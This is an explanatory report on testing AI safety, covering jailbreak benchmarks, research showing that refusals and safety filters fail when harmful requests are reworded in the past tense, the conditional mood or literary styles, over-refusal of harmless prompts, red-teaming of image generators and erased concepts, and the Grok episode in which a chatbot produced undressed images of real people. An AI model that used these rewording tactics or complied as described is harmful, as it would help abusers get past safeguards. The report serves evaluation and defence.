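MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark measures how much worse a model does under attack. Goel and colleagues started with 1,200 prompts on 12 types of hazard and recorded the share of answers that broke no rule. They then disguised every prompt with each tactic in a set of known jailbreaks and measured the share again. The resilience gap is the first share minus the second.

Under attack, the average score of 39 open-weight text models fell 19.8 percentage points, from 79.9% to 60.1%. All 39 did worse, and 35 dropped at least one grade on the benchmark's five-grade scale. In a smaller test with only two tactics, five models that read images as well as text fell by an average of 25.3 points.

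A small gap can mean that a model already gave many unacceptable answers before the attacks. A model that complied with every harmful request would have a gap of zero. Sexual content had the smallest gap of the 12 hazards, at 6.4 points, but also the lowest share of acceptable answers both before and after the attacks. The gap also gives every tactic equal weight, so weak tactics dilute the effect of strong ones, whereas an attacker would keep using whatever worked.

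Goel and colleagues also note that the October 2025 results cover only English, single exchanges and open-weight models, whose names they withheld. They warn against reading the score as a measure of risk, since an attacker may need to succeed only once.

A more serious doubt is whether the judge made the same errors with and without attacks. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* argues that using one judge for both halves of the test isolates the effect of the attacks, but that is true only if the errors were the same, and the published figures suggest they weren't. A judge that wrongly flags 29.7% of harmless answers would report violations on about 30% of prompts even for a perfectly safe model, yet the average reported rate without attacks was only 20%.

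The judge must therefore have raised fewer false alarms on ordinary answers than on its own test set, which Goel and colleagues had altered with the attack tactics. If its test-set error rates held under attack, the true violation rate under attack would be about 19% by the formula above, rather than the reported 40%, and much of the 20-point gap could be judge error. Error rates from a small test set may not carry over exactly to 39 different models, so this is a reason to doubt the size of the gap but doesn't prove that the attacks had no effect.

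MLCommons planned a full version for early 2026 with a more accurate judge, more languages and public rankings. In February, MLCommons (2026) introduced a method that begins by classifying single-message jailbreaks. This classification should clarify which tactics a score covers, but measuring how much safety the models really lose requires a better judge.

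## Testing whether a refusal survives rewording

A model may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks and wrote a blunt, a plain and an indirect version of each. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the plain ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Someone who tested only the blunt versions would have reported that the model refuses 98% of harmful requests, even though it refused only 47% of the indirect ones.

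Before release, testers can check whether a refusal depends on wording by giving the model a cluster of prompts that phrase the same request differently. But they have to make sure that the prompts all ask for the same thing, and that the answers differ because of the wording and not by chance.

### How to run the test

Studies differ in the details, but a sound test has six steps:

1. Choose the goals, which are the forbidden things the prompts will ask for. Add harmless requests on the same topics, so that the test also detects over-refusal.
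2. Write several wordings of each goal, or have a language model generate them. SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, uses 19 kinds of change. As listed in *PsychoSafe* (2026), they are five styles (such as slang and misspellings), five forms of persuasion, four ciphers and five translations.
3. Check that each new wording asks for the same thing, and rewrite or discard any that doesn't.
4. Send every wording several times, each time in a new conversation and with the same settings.
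5. Judge each answer against the original goal. A judge who sees only the softened question may excuse a dangerous answer because the question sounded innocent.
6. Report the result for each goal as well as the average.

Testers should use the same number of wordings and repeats for every model they compare, and have people check some of the verdicts.

### Counting by goal

The average refusal rate can't show whether failures are spread over many goals or concentrated in a few. Two other figures can:

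flip rate = goals with some wordings refused and others answered / all goals

always-refused share = goals refused in every wording / all goals

Suppose a model refuses 95% of prompts, and the tester tries 20 wordings of each goal. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that the model refuses all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If all the wordings of a goal succeed or fail together, the model refuses all 20 wordings for 95% of goals. The table also includes a case between these two.

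| How the failures are distributed | Average refusal rate | Always-refused share | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every wording of every goal has a 5% chance of failing | 95% | 36% | 64% |
| Half the goals never fail, and each wording of the others has a 10% chance | 95% | 56% | 44% |
| All wordings of a goal succeed or fail together | 95% | 95% | 0% |

An attacker who rephrases requests would succeed much more often with the first model than with the third. A low flip rate isn't good in itself, though, because a model that answered every harmful request would have a flip rate of zero.

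An average refusal rate can hide how often rewording changes a model's response. Gemma refused 78% of Karne's prompts across the three wordings, but it refused only 291 of the 647 goals (45%) in all three. Its flip rate was at least 53%. These figures count a prompt as answered if the model complied in any of eight tries.

Testing more wordings of each request makes the share refused under every wording a stricter measure, but testers still need to cover many different requests. Results for wordings of the same request tend to be correlated, so 20 wordings are weaker evidence than 20 separate requests. Testers also can't rely on mathematical guarantees instead, because those hold only for limited kinds of edit.

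### When a new wording is a new request

The hardest part of the test is deciding whether two prompts are requests for the same thing. If they aren't, it may be correct for the model to refuse one and answer the other.

| Change | Why a different answer might be right |
|---|---|
| A synonym | The new word may be vaguer, though this is seldom a problem |
| The past tense | The user may be asking about history |
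| A fictional frame | A scene has to be believable, but the method in it doesn't have to work |
| A stated purpose or job | Some users have a legitimate need for the information |
| An added task, such as analysing a text | The user may want an interpretation and not instructions |

To address this, Karne had two language models compare each new version with the original and approve it only if a good answer to either would satisfy the other. The models also checked that the targets, quantities and methods were unchanged, and two people reviewed a sample. Karne then had automated graders judge the answers against the original request. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them in a softer wording. Two graders agreed that 297 of these (86%) had received at least one harmful answer, so the softer wording leading to milder answers can't explain most of the change.

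A remaining objection is that some of the indirect versions used a fictional or hypothetical frame, and such prompts are more likely than the blunt one to come from novelists. For some goals this hardly matters, because a working recipe for a nerve agent is as dangerous in a novel as anywhere else. For others, such as a security tool, the harm depends on who is asking. Testers should decide in advance which frames ought to change the answer and put those prompts in a separate cluster.

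*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) studied harmless requests that eight models refused. Replacing one alarming word with a harmless synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. In 57 prompts, the trigger was a phrase such as "without getting caught". Deleting the phrase lowered the refusal rate by 4 to 50 points, but the paper reports these results separately because the deletion changes the request.

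The gap can be far larger when an edit changes what the user would receive. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) rewrote 265 refused prompts to ask for something different, and the models complied with 263 of them every time. A tester who mistook these rewrites for rewordings would have reported that almost none of the refusals survived rewording.

Testers can also reword the part of a prompt that they suspect is affecting refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more often when the prompt invoked a lawyer or a supreme court. To check whether a particular phrase was responsible, the researchers paraphrased the lawyer prompt and tried it on 200 requests. Llama refused 11 requests with one version and 12 with the other, so it was responding to the claim of authority rather than the phrasing. With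 Apertus, another open-weight model, refusals rose from 34 to 57. Both counts were well above the number without a legal claim, but the phrasing clearly mattered too.

### Separating wording from chance

A model can refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next, so some of the changes seen in a rewording test have nothing to do with wording. Suppose a model refuses a request 90% of the time however the user phrases it. If a tester tries 20 wordings once each, there is an 88% chance that the model will comply at least once, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the refusal depends on wording. The chance would be the same if the tester sent the original prompt 20 times.

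In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Four small open-weight models each answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words, and the seed is the number that starts the random sequence. A judge classified each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one verdict.

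Part of this variation came from borderline answers. On average, 24.9% of prompts flipped under the three-way rule, but only 11.4% did when partial help counted as a refusal. Instability also varied by type of request. In a closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, but no self-harm requests were.

At temperature zero, which should remove the deliberate randomness, 5% to 12% of prompts still flipped, compared with 13% to 24% at the highest setting. The judge caused some of the flips at temperature zero, including at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81, by giving different verdicts on identical answers.

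Larsen's rates can't serve as a baseline for a study that sends each prompt five times, because fewer tries produce fewer flips.

Computer hardware adds a smaller source of variation. Servers save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. Changing the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can alter the rounding and occasionally change a close decision. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested this on three small models. An automated count found that 0.51% of safety verdicts changed with the batch. One reviewer then checked 63 apparent changes by hand and found only 17 to be genuine, for a corrected rate of about 0.16%.

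Across 15 models, the uncorrected rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, and more of the changes were towards refusal than away from it. Kadadekar also reran 55 suspect cases, of which 22 flipped on standard software and none flipped on software that keeps the arithmetic the same whatever the batch. Batching therefore causes too few changes to explain a result like Karne's, but it is a good reason to test a model on the software that customers will use.

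Testers can separate the effect of wording from chance by running each prompt wording several times and comparing the differences between wordings with the differences within them. If each wording is run eight times and the true refusal rate is 90%, the measured rates would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points even if wording had no effect, so only a larger spread is evidence that the wording matters.

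Another useful check is a placebo edit, which replaces a word unrelated to the refusal. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, placebo edits moved the refusal rate by at most two points, which is consistent with no effect. The drop of up to 28 points from replacing alarming words was therefore not just a result of editing the prompt.

This control also deals with a selection problem. If testers choose prompts because a model refused them once, some will succeed the next time even unedited. The door-in-the-face study used each prompt's record of refusals to estimate that about 29 of its 265 rewrites would always succeed if rewriting had no effect, far fewer than the 263 that did.

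Chance can't explain Karne's result either. Random flips should go in both directions, but 344 requests were refused when worded bluntly and answered when worded more softly, while at most 12 could have gone the other way.

### Tense, style and language

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion showed that putting a harmful request in the past tense could be enough to get an answer. They attributed this to a lack of past-tense examples in refusal training and found that adding such examples fixed the problem.

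The past tense is one of several grammatical changes that can get a harmful request past a refusal. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms, including questions, passives and conditionals. They tested 16 open-weight models and tried each prompt ten times. With the most effective form, the share of requests that succeeded at least once was 15 to 71 percentage points higher than with commands.

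Picking the worst of seven forms exaggerates the effect a little, since one of them will usually look bad by chance. But the conditional was the worst form for all 16 models, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The researchers checked every form for correct grammar, but a conditional can still be a slightly different request. That problem is limited because the judge counted only harmful answers as successes.

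*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) makes much larger changes to the wording, using a language model to recast harmful prompts from AILuminate in literary and scholarly styles. Across 31 models, the attack success rate rose from 3.84% for the original prompts to 55.75% overall. The body of the paper gives 55.14% for the rewrites alone. The most effective style succeeded 65% of the time and the least effective 37%.

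Besides changing the style, each of these rewrites hid the harmful request in a text and gave the model a task, such as interpreting the text, that would lead it to produce the forbidden content. Galisai and colleagues intended the rewrites to preserve the request's goal but describe no separate check that they did. Their instructions to the judges include the model's answer but not the request, and require the judges to mark an answer unsafe when in doubt. A judge following these instructions may well mark a long analysis of a sinister text unsafe even if the analysis is harmless.

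The 55.75% is therefore better read as the success rate of a family of jailbreaks than as the effect of rewording alone. Still, the 3.84% poorly predicted how these models would respond to a less obvious request. The results ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. All of the models date from April 2026 or earlier, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

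Refusals seem to survive translation better than a change of tense. According to the past-tense study, current training methods carry over effectively between languages, possibly because models represent the same concept similarly in different languages but have to represent different tenses differently. Microsoft's tests of Phi-3.5 fit this account, but they covered only languages with plenty of text online. SORRY-Bench's translations into Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi are a harder test.

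A cluster of translated prompts needs a fluent speaker to check the translations and a judge that can assess responses in that language. Otherwise, a mistranslation can look like a jailbreak. A model that writes the language badly may also stop refusing but give no useful help.

### Rewording over several messages

A user can also spread a request over a conversation. For a fair comparison, testers should keep the final goal the same in the one-message and many-message versions, and judge each conversation as a whole. Most of the studies above sent single messages, so they are weak evidence about long conversations. Karne's and Klerings's were also limited to English.

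The door-in-the-face study is an exception. It tested the persuasion technique of that name, in which someone makes a large request, expects a refusal, and then asks for less. When the smaller request was for a simple verdict, the technique raised Claude Opus 5's compliance by 36.5 percentage points compared with making that request at the start. But models had usually declined to give those verdicts because they lacked grounds for them, not because the answers would be dangerous.

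The technique didn't significantly raise any model's compliance with requests that the models had refused in public safety benchmarks. Most of these requests sought practical help. The largest gain was four points, for GPT-5 mini, while Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. An earlier refusal in the conversation may therefore make a model more cautious. A trick that works on an opinion question may not work on a dangerous request.

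### Inconsistent refusal of harmless requests

Rewording a harmless prompt can also cause a model to refuse it. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built ParaGuard to study this. They took 2,000 harmless prompts from three over-refusal benchmarks and generated five paraphrases of each. Software then removed paraphrases that changed the meaning too much, barely changed the wording, or had the wrong level of apparent risk, which left about 10,000 prompts.

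ParaGuard's measures start from each refused prompt and find the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. Software then scores each pair:

confusion score = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

Drift is the difference in meaning between the prompts' tokens. The probability shift is the difference in how likely the model finds each token, and the perplexity contrast is the difference in how surprising it finds the whole prompt. The average score for the five pairs is the refused prompt's confusion index. Three figures then summarise a model:

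- The overall confusion index is the average over all refused prompts.
- The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts that score at least 0.75.
- The confusion depth is the standard deviation of the scores.

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but Mistral's confusion rate was 41% and Qwen's was 0.4%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Qwen's refusals are much more consistent, and that the refusal rate alone would not show this difference.

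That conclusion depends on an indirect measure. The software searches everything the model accepted for similar prompts, so the five it finds need not be paraphrases of the refused prompt. The score also rises when the model processes two prompts differently, which isn't the same as giving contradictory answers to one request. The meaning filter was also loose, requiring a similarity of only 0.60 on a scale where identical prompts score 1. The share of clusters containing both refused and accepted prompts would be easier to interpret.

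Newer models may be less sensitive to the wording of harmless tasks. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open-weight models to classify texts, using nine versions of the instructions and 15 personas, such as a Muslim or a disabled person. Trying every combination on every text was impractical, so they drew ten combinations at random for each text. Prompt wording and persona mattered less in more capable models, while the choice of model and task mattered more.

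Llama 2 13B refused 87% of requests to rate offensive language, and the later Llama 3.2 3B improved on this by refusing only 0.1%. But Google's Gemma 2 models refused more often than the first Gemma models.

### Filters that miss the same requests

Karne also tested whether filters catch the requests that a model wrongly answers. Each filter in the table was set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The last column covers the 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly.

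| Filter | Blunt requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Answered requests missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 15% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 40% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 59% | 153 |

All four filters, like the model, became weaker as the wording softened. With Qwen3Guard in front of Gemma, only about 3 of the 647 blunt requests would have got past both layers, compared with about 250 of the indirect ones. A developer who tested only with blunt requests would think the combination was strong.

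Karne also tried three monitors that look for signs of harm in the model's internal activity, and they missed between 259 and 270 of the 344 requests. Using all seven filters together, at the same overall rate of false alarms, missed 184, which was worse than gpt-oss-safeguard on its own.

Rewording can also mislead filters that check a model's replies. In an example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), a filter scored the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 for safety. It scored "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, which counts as unsafe, although both sentences decline to help.

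The pair tested six filters on paraphrased replies. When a filter had confidently rated the original reply safe, paraphrasing changed the verdict in fewer than 1% of cases. When it had confidently rated the reply unsafe, paraphrasing changed the verdict in 36% to 75% of cases. Several of these percentages are round numbers, such as 50% and 75%, which suggests that few replies were in the unsafe group. The pattern is still worrying, because rephrasing a harmful reply could get it past the filter.

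### Why wording matters

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), as summarised by Galisai and colleagues, offered two explanations for why safety training can fail. One is that a model's training to be helpful competes with its training to be safe, so a prompt can set one against the other. The other, mismatched generalization, is that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than general training does. A model may therefore be able to interpret a request in an unusual style without having learned to refuse it.

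In 2024, Qi and colleagues suggested that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of a reply. A model that has learned little more than to open with an apology may give a full answer if something gets it past that opening. To address this, they trained models to recover after a reply had started badly. Klerings and colleagues later found that this kind of training didn't stop failures caused by changes in grammar.

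They also found direct evidence of narrow training. In three public collections of post-training data, between 59% and 87% of the English prompts ended with a command, depending on the model and the stage of training. To test whether this mattered, they looked inside a small Gemma 2 model for a feature that responds to commands. When they strengthened it, the model refused every harmful request that it had answered in another grammatical form. Strengthening random features had the same effect only 18% of the time.

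Weakening the command feature made the model give harmful answers to only 8% of the commands it had refused, so the refusals also depended heavily on what was requested.

Karne found a related shortcut in the filter Qwen3Guard. Karne measured how the filter's internal activity differed between blunt and indirect versions of a request, then added that difference to its activity as it processed indirect requests, leaving their text unchanged. The share of answered requests that the filter flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A difference calculated only from harmless requests worked almost as well, which suggests that the filter treated bluntness as a sign of harm.

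The two studies disagree about whether models still recognise harm when a request is reworded. Klerings and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to separate harmful from harmless requests about equally well in every grammatical form. Karne found that the internal signs of harm became weaker as the wording softened. Both may be right, because a change of grammar can leave the alarming words in place, whereas Karne's indirect versions avoided them. The classifier was also only about 70% accurate, so it could have missed a moderate change.

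*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) removed alarming words from harmful prompts, and a Qwen model still refused all of them. The model had also refused every prompt in its original wording, so the test could have missed a small effect. In SmolLM2, which refuses less often, removing the words lowered the refusal rate from 66% to 59%. Harmless prompts that sounded alarming were refused only 12% of the time. In these models, refusal clearly depended more on whether a prompt was harmful than on whether it contained alarming words.

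### Training for consistency

Developers can try to make a filter reason about the rules instead of reacting to familiar words. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, reasons about whether a request breaks a written policy. In Karne's test, its flag rate varied by 17 points between blunt and indirect requests, compared with 79 points for Llama Guard 3. It still missed 44% of answered requests, though the other filters missed more, and it caught the fewest blunt requests. It is far larger than the other filters, which may account for some of its advantage.

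A more direct method is to train on sets of paraphrases. Pinneri and Louizos had each filter score every paraphrase of a reply, chose one target score for the set, and trained the filter to score each paraphrase close to that target. When they used the average score as the target, the filters drifted towards calling everything safe, so the researchers chose a lower target whenever a few paraphrases had unusually high safety scores.

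This training cut the average flip rate from 45% to 25% for the larger Llama Guard model and from 28% to 9% for IBM's larger Granite Guardian. Accuracy on a separate safety benchmark improved slightly for most of the filters. Results were more mixed for styles the training hadn't included, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Among replies Granite Guardian had confidently rated safe, the flip rate rose from 19% to 27%.

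Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests in all three wordings and tested it on the rest. The share of answered indirect requests that it caught rose from 24% to 98%. But it began flagging 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, because every indirect example in its training data had been harmful. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data reduced these false alarms to 1.1%, while the filter still caught 89% of the harmful requests. It also caught an average of 55% of harmful prompts on 24 benchmarks it hadn't seen, up from 44%.

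The retrained filter flagged 9% of harmless requests that contain alarming words, up from 0.4%. Karne tried to fix this with 1,350 harmless prompts from an over-refusal benchmark, but these erased the filter's gains on the unseen benchmarks. Those prompts are mostly indirect and close to harmful topics, like many jailbreaks, so the filter learned to treat that style as harmless. Harmless requests with alarming words, written in all three wordings, worked better. Combined with a penalty for changing the filter's earlier scores on harmless text, they cut the false alarms to 4.8%.

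Varying the wording of safety training examples can also improve a model's refusals. Klerings and colleagues trained a base version of Llama 3.1 8B with safety examples written only as commands. When harmful requests were phrased in the conditional, 85% succeeded at least once in ten tries. When the safety examples used many grammatical forms, the figure fell to 8%, with little change in the model's general abilities.

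The same training made the model more vulnerable to ordinary commands. None had succeeded against the first version, but 23% succeeded against the second, probably because its training included fewer safety examples phrased as commands. A developer who retested only the unusual wordings would have missed this weakness.

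## Red-teaming image generators

An image generator can turn a harmless-looking prompt into a picture that breaks its developer's rules, so testers have to examine both the prompt and the picture. In many products, they also have to examine photographs that users upload.

### What a refusal looks like

Suppose a user asks for a gory battle scene that the developer's rules forbid. A prompt filter checks the text first, and if it blocks the request, the user sees a message. Otherwise, some products have a language model rewrite the text. In 2023, for example, OpenAI had ChatGPT expand short requests into detailed descriptions for its image generator, DALL-E 3. A rewriter can also leave things out, so the generator may receive a description of a battlefield with no blood.

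The generator then makes the picture. A diffusion model, long the most common kind, starts with random noise and removes it in small steps, guided by the description. Finally, an output classifier checks the picture and can withhold it. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight generators, showed a black image in place of a withheld picture.

A careless test can miscount several of these outcomes:

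| What the user gets | What probably happened | How a test can miscount it |
|---|---|---|
| A message | A filter or the model declined | As a technical error, if the judge expects a picture |
| A blank image | The output classifier blocked a finished picture | As a success for the attacker, if the judge only looks for an apology |
| A sanitised picture | The rewriter or generator dropped the forbidden part | As a success for the attacker, if the judge only checks that a picture came back |
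| An unrelated harmless picture | The generator misunderstood the prompt | As proof that a safeguard worked |

A blank image is a refusal, but the generator has probably made the forbidden picture and only a final filter has blocked it. Anyone who runs an open-weight generator on their own computer can switch that filter off.

Sanitised pictures also hide over-refusal. A nursing teacher who asks for a picture of an infected wound and gets healthy skin may conclude that the model draws badly. To detect this, testers need to check whether harmless requests produce what the user asked for.

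Many products return several pictures for each prompt, which affects the count of successes in the same way as allowing several tries. A report should therefore state whether its success rate is per picture or per prompt.

### Prompts that look innocent

The best-known public test of this problem is *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024), a contest to collect "implicitly adversarial" prompts, which seem safe but lead to unsafe pictures. Its first round ran from July to October 2023, so the results are out of date for current models, but the weaknesses it found are still worth testing for.

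Some of these weaknesses come from the difference between words and pictures. Ketchup and red paint sound harmless in a prompt but can look like blood in a picture. Generators often ignored negations and drew what the user had asked them to leave out. They also filled the gaps in vague prompts with stereotypes. Other prompts relied on a phrase that is innocent in one culture but has a second meaning in another. A prompt about people eating certain ordinary foods produced racist stereotypes of Black people.

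Contestants typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. The pictures appeared in random order without the models' names. When contestants found a harmful picture, they submitted it, named the type of harm and the trick they had used, and rewrote the prompt to describe what the picture showed. Five trained raters checked each submission. Contestants earned points for each rater who considered the prompt safe and the picture unsafe, and a bonus for variety discouraged them from repeating one trick.

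In all, 214 people tried about 12,000 different prompts, and 88 of them submitted 1,518 pairs of prompts and pictures. One person tried more than 7,000 prompts and made over a third of the submissions, so the raw totals partly reflect what that person chose to look for. Quaye and colleagues included only a random sample of that person's work in their analysis.

For half of the submissions, contestants said that they had used no particular attack. Ordinary users could presumably come across such pictures by accident.

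The contest found fewer innocent prompts than its design suggests. According to the published breakdown, the raters accepted the prompt but rejected the picture in only about 470 cases, or 31% of submissions. In many of the others, they had doubts about the prompt as well. A perfect prompt filter would still have let the 470 or so failures through.

Later rounds brought the collection to 6,105 prompts, which *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) used as a starting point for red-teaming with AI. Removing duplicates left 3,748, with eight times as many in the sexual category as in the hate category. The researchers therefore drew 250 prompts from each of four categories, from as many contestants as possible. This gave hate, violence and bias the same weight as sexual content, which would otherwise have mostly determined the success rate.

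### Automated search

The automated loop of attacker, target and judge also works on image generators. The attacker's prompt has to look harmless enough to pass the filter but keep enough of its meaning for the generator to draw the forbidden content. An attacker rewarded only for passing the filter will soon produce nonsense, so the judge has to score the picture.

Quaye and colleagues describe several early examples of prompts that get past image generators' filters. Yang and colleagues built a program that altered small pieces of a prompt to get past the filters of DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Millière found that invented words, some made from fragments of different languages, could get past keyword filters because a generator may respond to a word that no filter lists.

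Rando and colleagues reverse-engineered Stable Diffusion 1.4's filter and found that it blocked sexual content but not violence or gore. The filter's designers had left violence out of its scope, so violent images could get through without any clever search for a way around it. A test that covered only nudity would have missed this.

An automated search can also exploit errors in the classifier that scores its images. After thousands of attempts, it may have found harmless pictures that the classifier mislabels, such as a heap of red cloth scored as gore, so people should check a sample of the flagged images.

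### Checking whether an erased concept is gone

Developers sometimes try to remove a concept from the generator itself, so that a filter has nothing to catch. They can leave pictures of the concept out of the training data, or they can alter the trained model's weights, a method called concept erasure.

The obvious test is to ask for the concept by name, but the model may have lost only the link between the word and the picture. More thorough tests correspond to attackers with more access:

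- **Ordinary users** can try synonyms, descriptions and other languages.
- **Users of editing tools** can supply a picture that already contains part of the concept and ask the model to complete it.
- **People with the weights** can search for an artificial input, one that matches no real word, that brings the concept back. They can also retrain the model briefly and measure how quickly it relearns.

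In 2023 Minh Pham and colleagues tried the artificial-input test on several erasure methods. They recovered supposedly erased concepts without changing the models' weights, and found that none of the methods had fully removed its target. A developer who had tested only by prompting with the concept's name would have thought the erasure worked.

Removing training pictures may not be enough either. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports a preliminary result from Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University. Her team automatically filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children, and the model could still produce a child wearing glasses. The result shows that the share of pictures removed is a poor measure of what the model can no longer draw. It doesn't show what complete removal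 would do, because the remaining 6% may have been enough to teach the concept.

Testers should also ask for related harmless pictures, because a model that has lost nudity by losing the human body is not much use.

### Judging pictures

Automated judges make mistakes on pictures, as they do on text, but human raters also disagree about what a picture shows. The table compares what the Adversarial Nibbler contestants reported with what the raters saw.

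| Type of harm | Contestants | At least one of five raters | At least three of five raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |

A majority vote works reasonably well for nudity, but it leaves almost no images labelled as stereotypes. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's judgements of stereotypes depend heavily on their background and experience. The raters were 14 trained professionals, probably a much less diverse group than the contestants. A developer who used a majority vote could report that these models almost never produced stereotypes, when the raters may not have recognised them.

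It is better to publish the counts at several levels of rater agreement, as Quaye and colleagues did, than to count every picture that a single rater objects to, which would overcount harmful pictures. It is also better to recruit raters from the groups that the pictures depict.

Quaye and colleagues also compared the raters with a set of automated classifiers. Checking the picture worked far better than checking the prompt. The text classifiers passed 69% of the prompts that people considered unsafe, while the image classifiers passed 14% of the unsafe pictures. An item counted as unsafe if fewer than three of the five raters called it safe, so these figures include some doubtful cases. The submissions were also chosen to be difficult, so a filter would probably miss a smaller share in ordinary use.

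Testers have to check likeness separately, because a nudity or violence classifier can't identify whether an image shows a real person. A sexual picture of an invented adult may break only a company's rules, while the same picture with a real person's face may be a crime. Testers can use software or human raters to compare the face with a reference photograph, but they have to decide in advance how close a match counts. They should test private individuals as well as celebrities, because a prompt filter that blocks famous names doesn't protect someone whose face comes from an uploaded photograph.

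### Uploaded photographs and the Grok episode

Editing tools greatly increase the number of cases to test. An instruction to change someone's clothes is routine for an online shop that has its model's consent, but it can be abusive if the photograph shows a classmate. Neither the instruction nor the photograph shows whether the person agreed. Testers therefore have to vary both, and ten instructions and ten photographs make 100 cases before anyone rewords a prompt. They can use photographs of adults who have consented to the test. They should also try a series of small edits and compare the last picture with the original, since each step may look acceptable by itself.

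The chatbot Grok showed what can happen when an image-editing tool is released without adequate limits. Its developer, xAI (now SpaceXAI), had given Grok an account on the social network X. Around the start of 2026, according to widespread reports, users got the account to create and share undressed images of real people and sexualised images of children. The UK regulator Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X on January 12.

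The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images the group examined showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. The figures show that such images weren't rare and didn't take a skilled attacker to produce. They aren't attack success rates, because they exclude requests that Grok refused and because minimal attire includes swimwear on people who may have agreed to the picture.

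This was a failure of scope, because the danger came from combining a photo editor with a social network. Users could edit photographs of people who weren't using Grok and spread the results on the same site. A red team that only typed text prompts into a private chat could have missed this. It isn't publicly known what xAI tested beforehand. According to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026), Ofcom set out to determine, among other things, whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service.

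By January 15, X had told Ofcom that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. X's commitment to stop the tool from "undressing" real people covered only places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). A tester in one country might see a refusal while a tester elsewhere gets the image, so testers have to record where they run each retest.

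In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit AI-generated material still on the Grok platform. Some of it could predate the fix. A proper retest would have to check both whether Grok still makes such images and whether the company has removed the old ones.

Other governments acted faster than Ofcom could. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, India demanded an audit, and the EU opened formal proceedings against X, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* reports that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office also began an investigation.

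Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law when it last updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on October 14. It had found that some accounts without age checks could see pornography on X in certain circumstances, and X fixed this. But Ofcom said the flaw wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok. It then temporarily dropped the child-protection duties from the case to focus on illegal content.

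The law also had a gap in scope. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom could investigate X but not the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act didn't cover images the chatbot made there for one user. The same model could therefore make the same image in two products, and Ofcom could examine only one of them.

### When the test itself may be illegal

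A red team can test for violent pictures by trying to make some, but a successful attempt to make sexual imagery of children may be a crime. Making or possessing such images, even AI-generated ones, is illegal in the UK and generally illegal in the US. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) concludes that legal consequences may extend beyond the users who request the images to researchers, independent developers and company representatives.

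Testers therefore use lawful substitutes. The child-safety charity Thorn suggests that a generator that can draw both children and nude adults should be considered capable of combining them. Testers can check for each ability separately without making anything illegal. If they find both, they can assume the model is capable and test its safeguards instead, for example by sending requests to the prompt filter with the generator disconnected.

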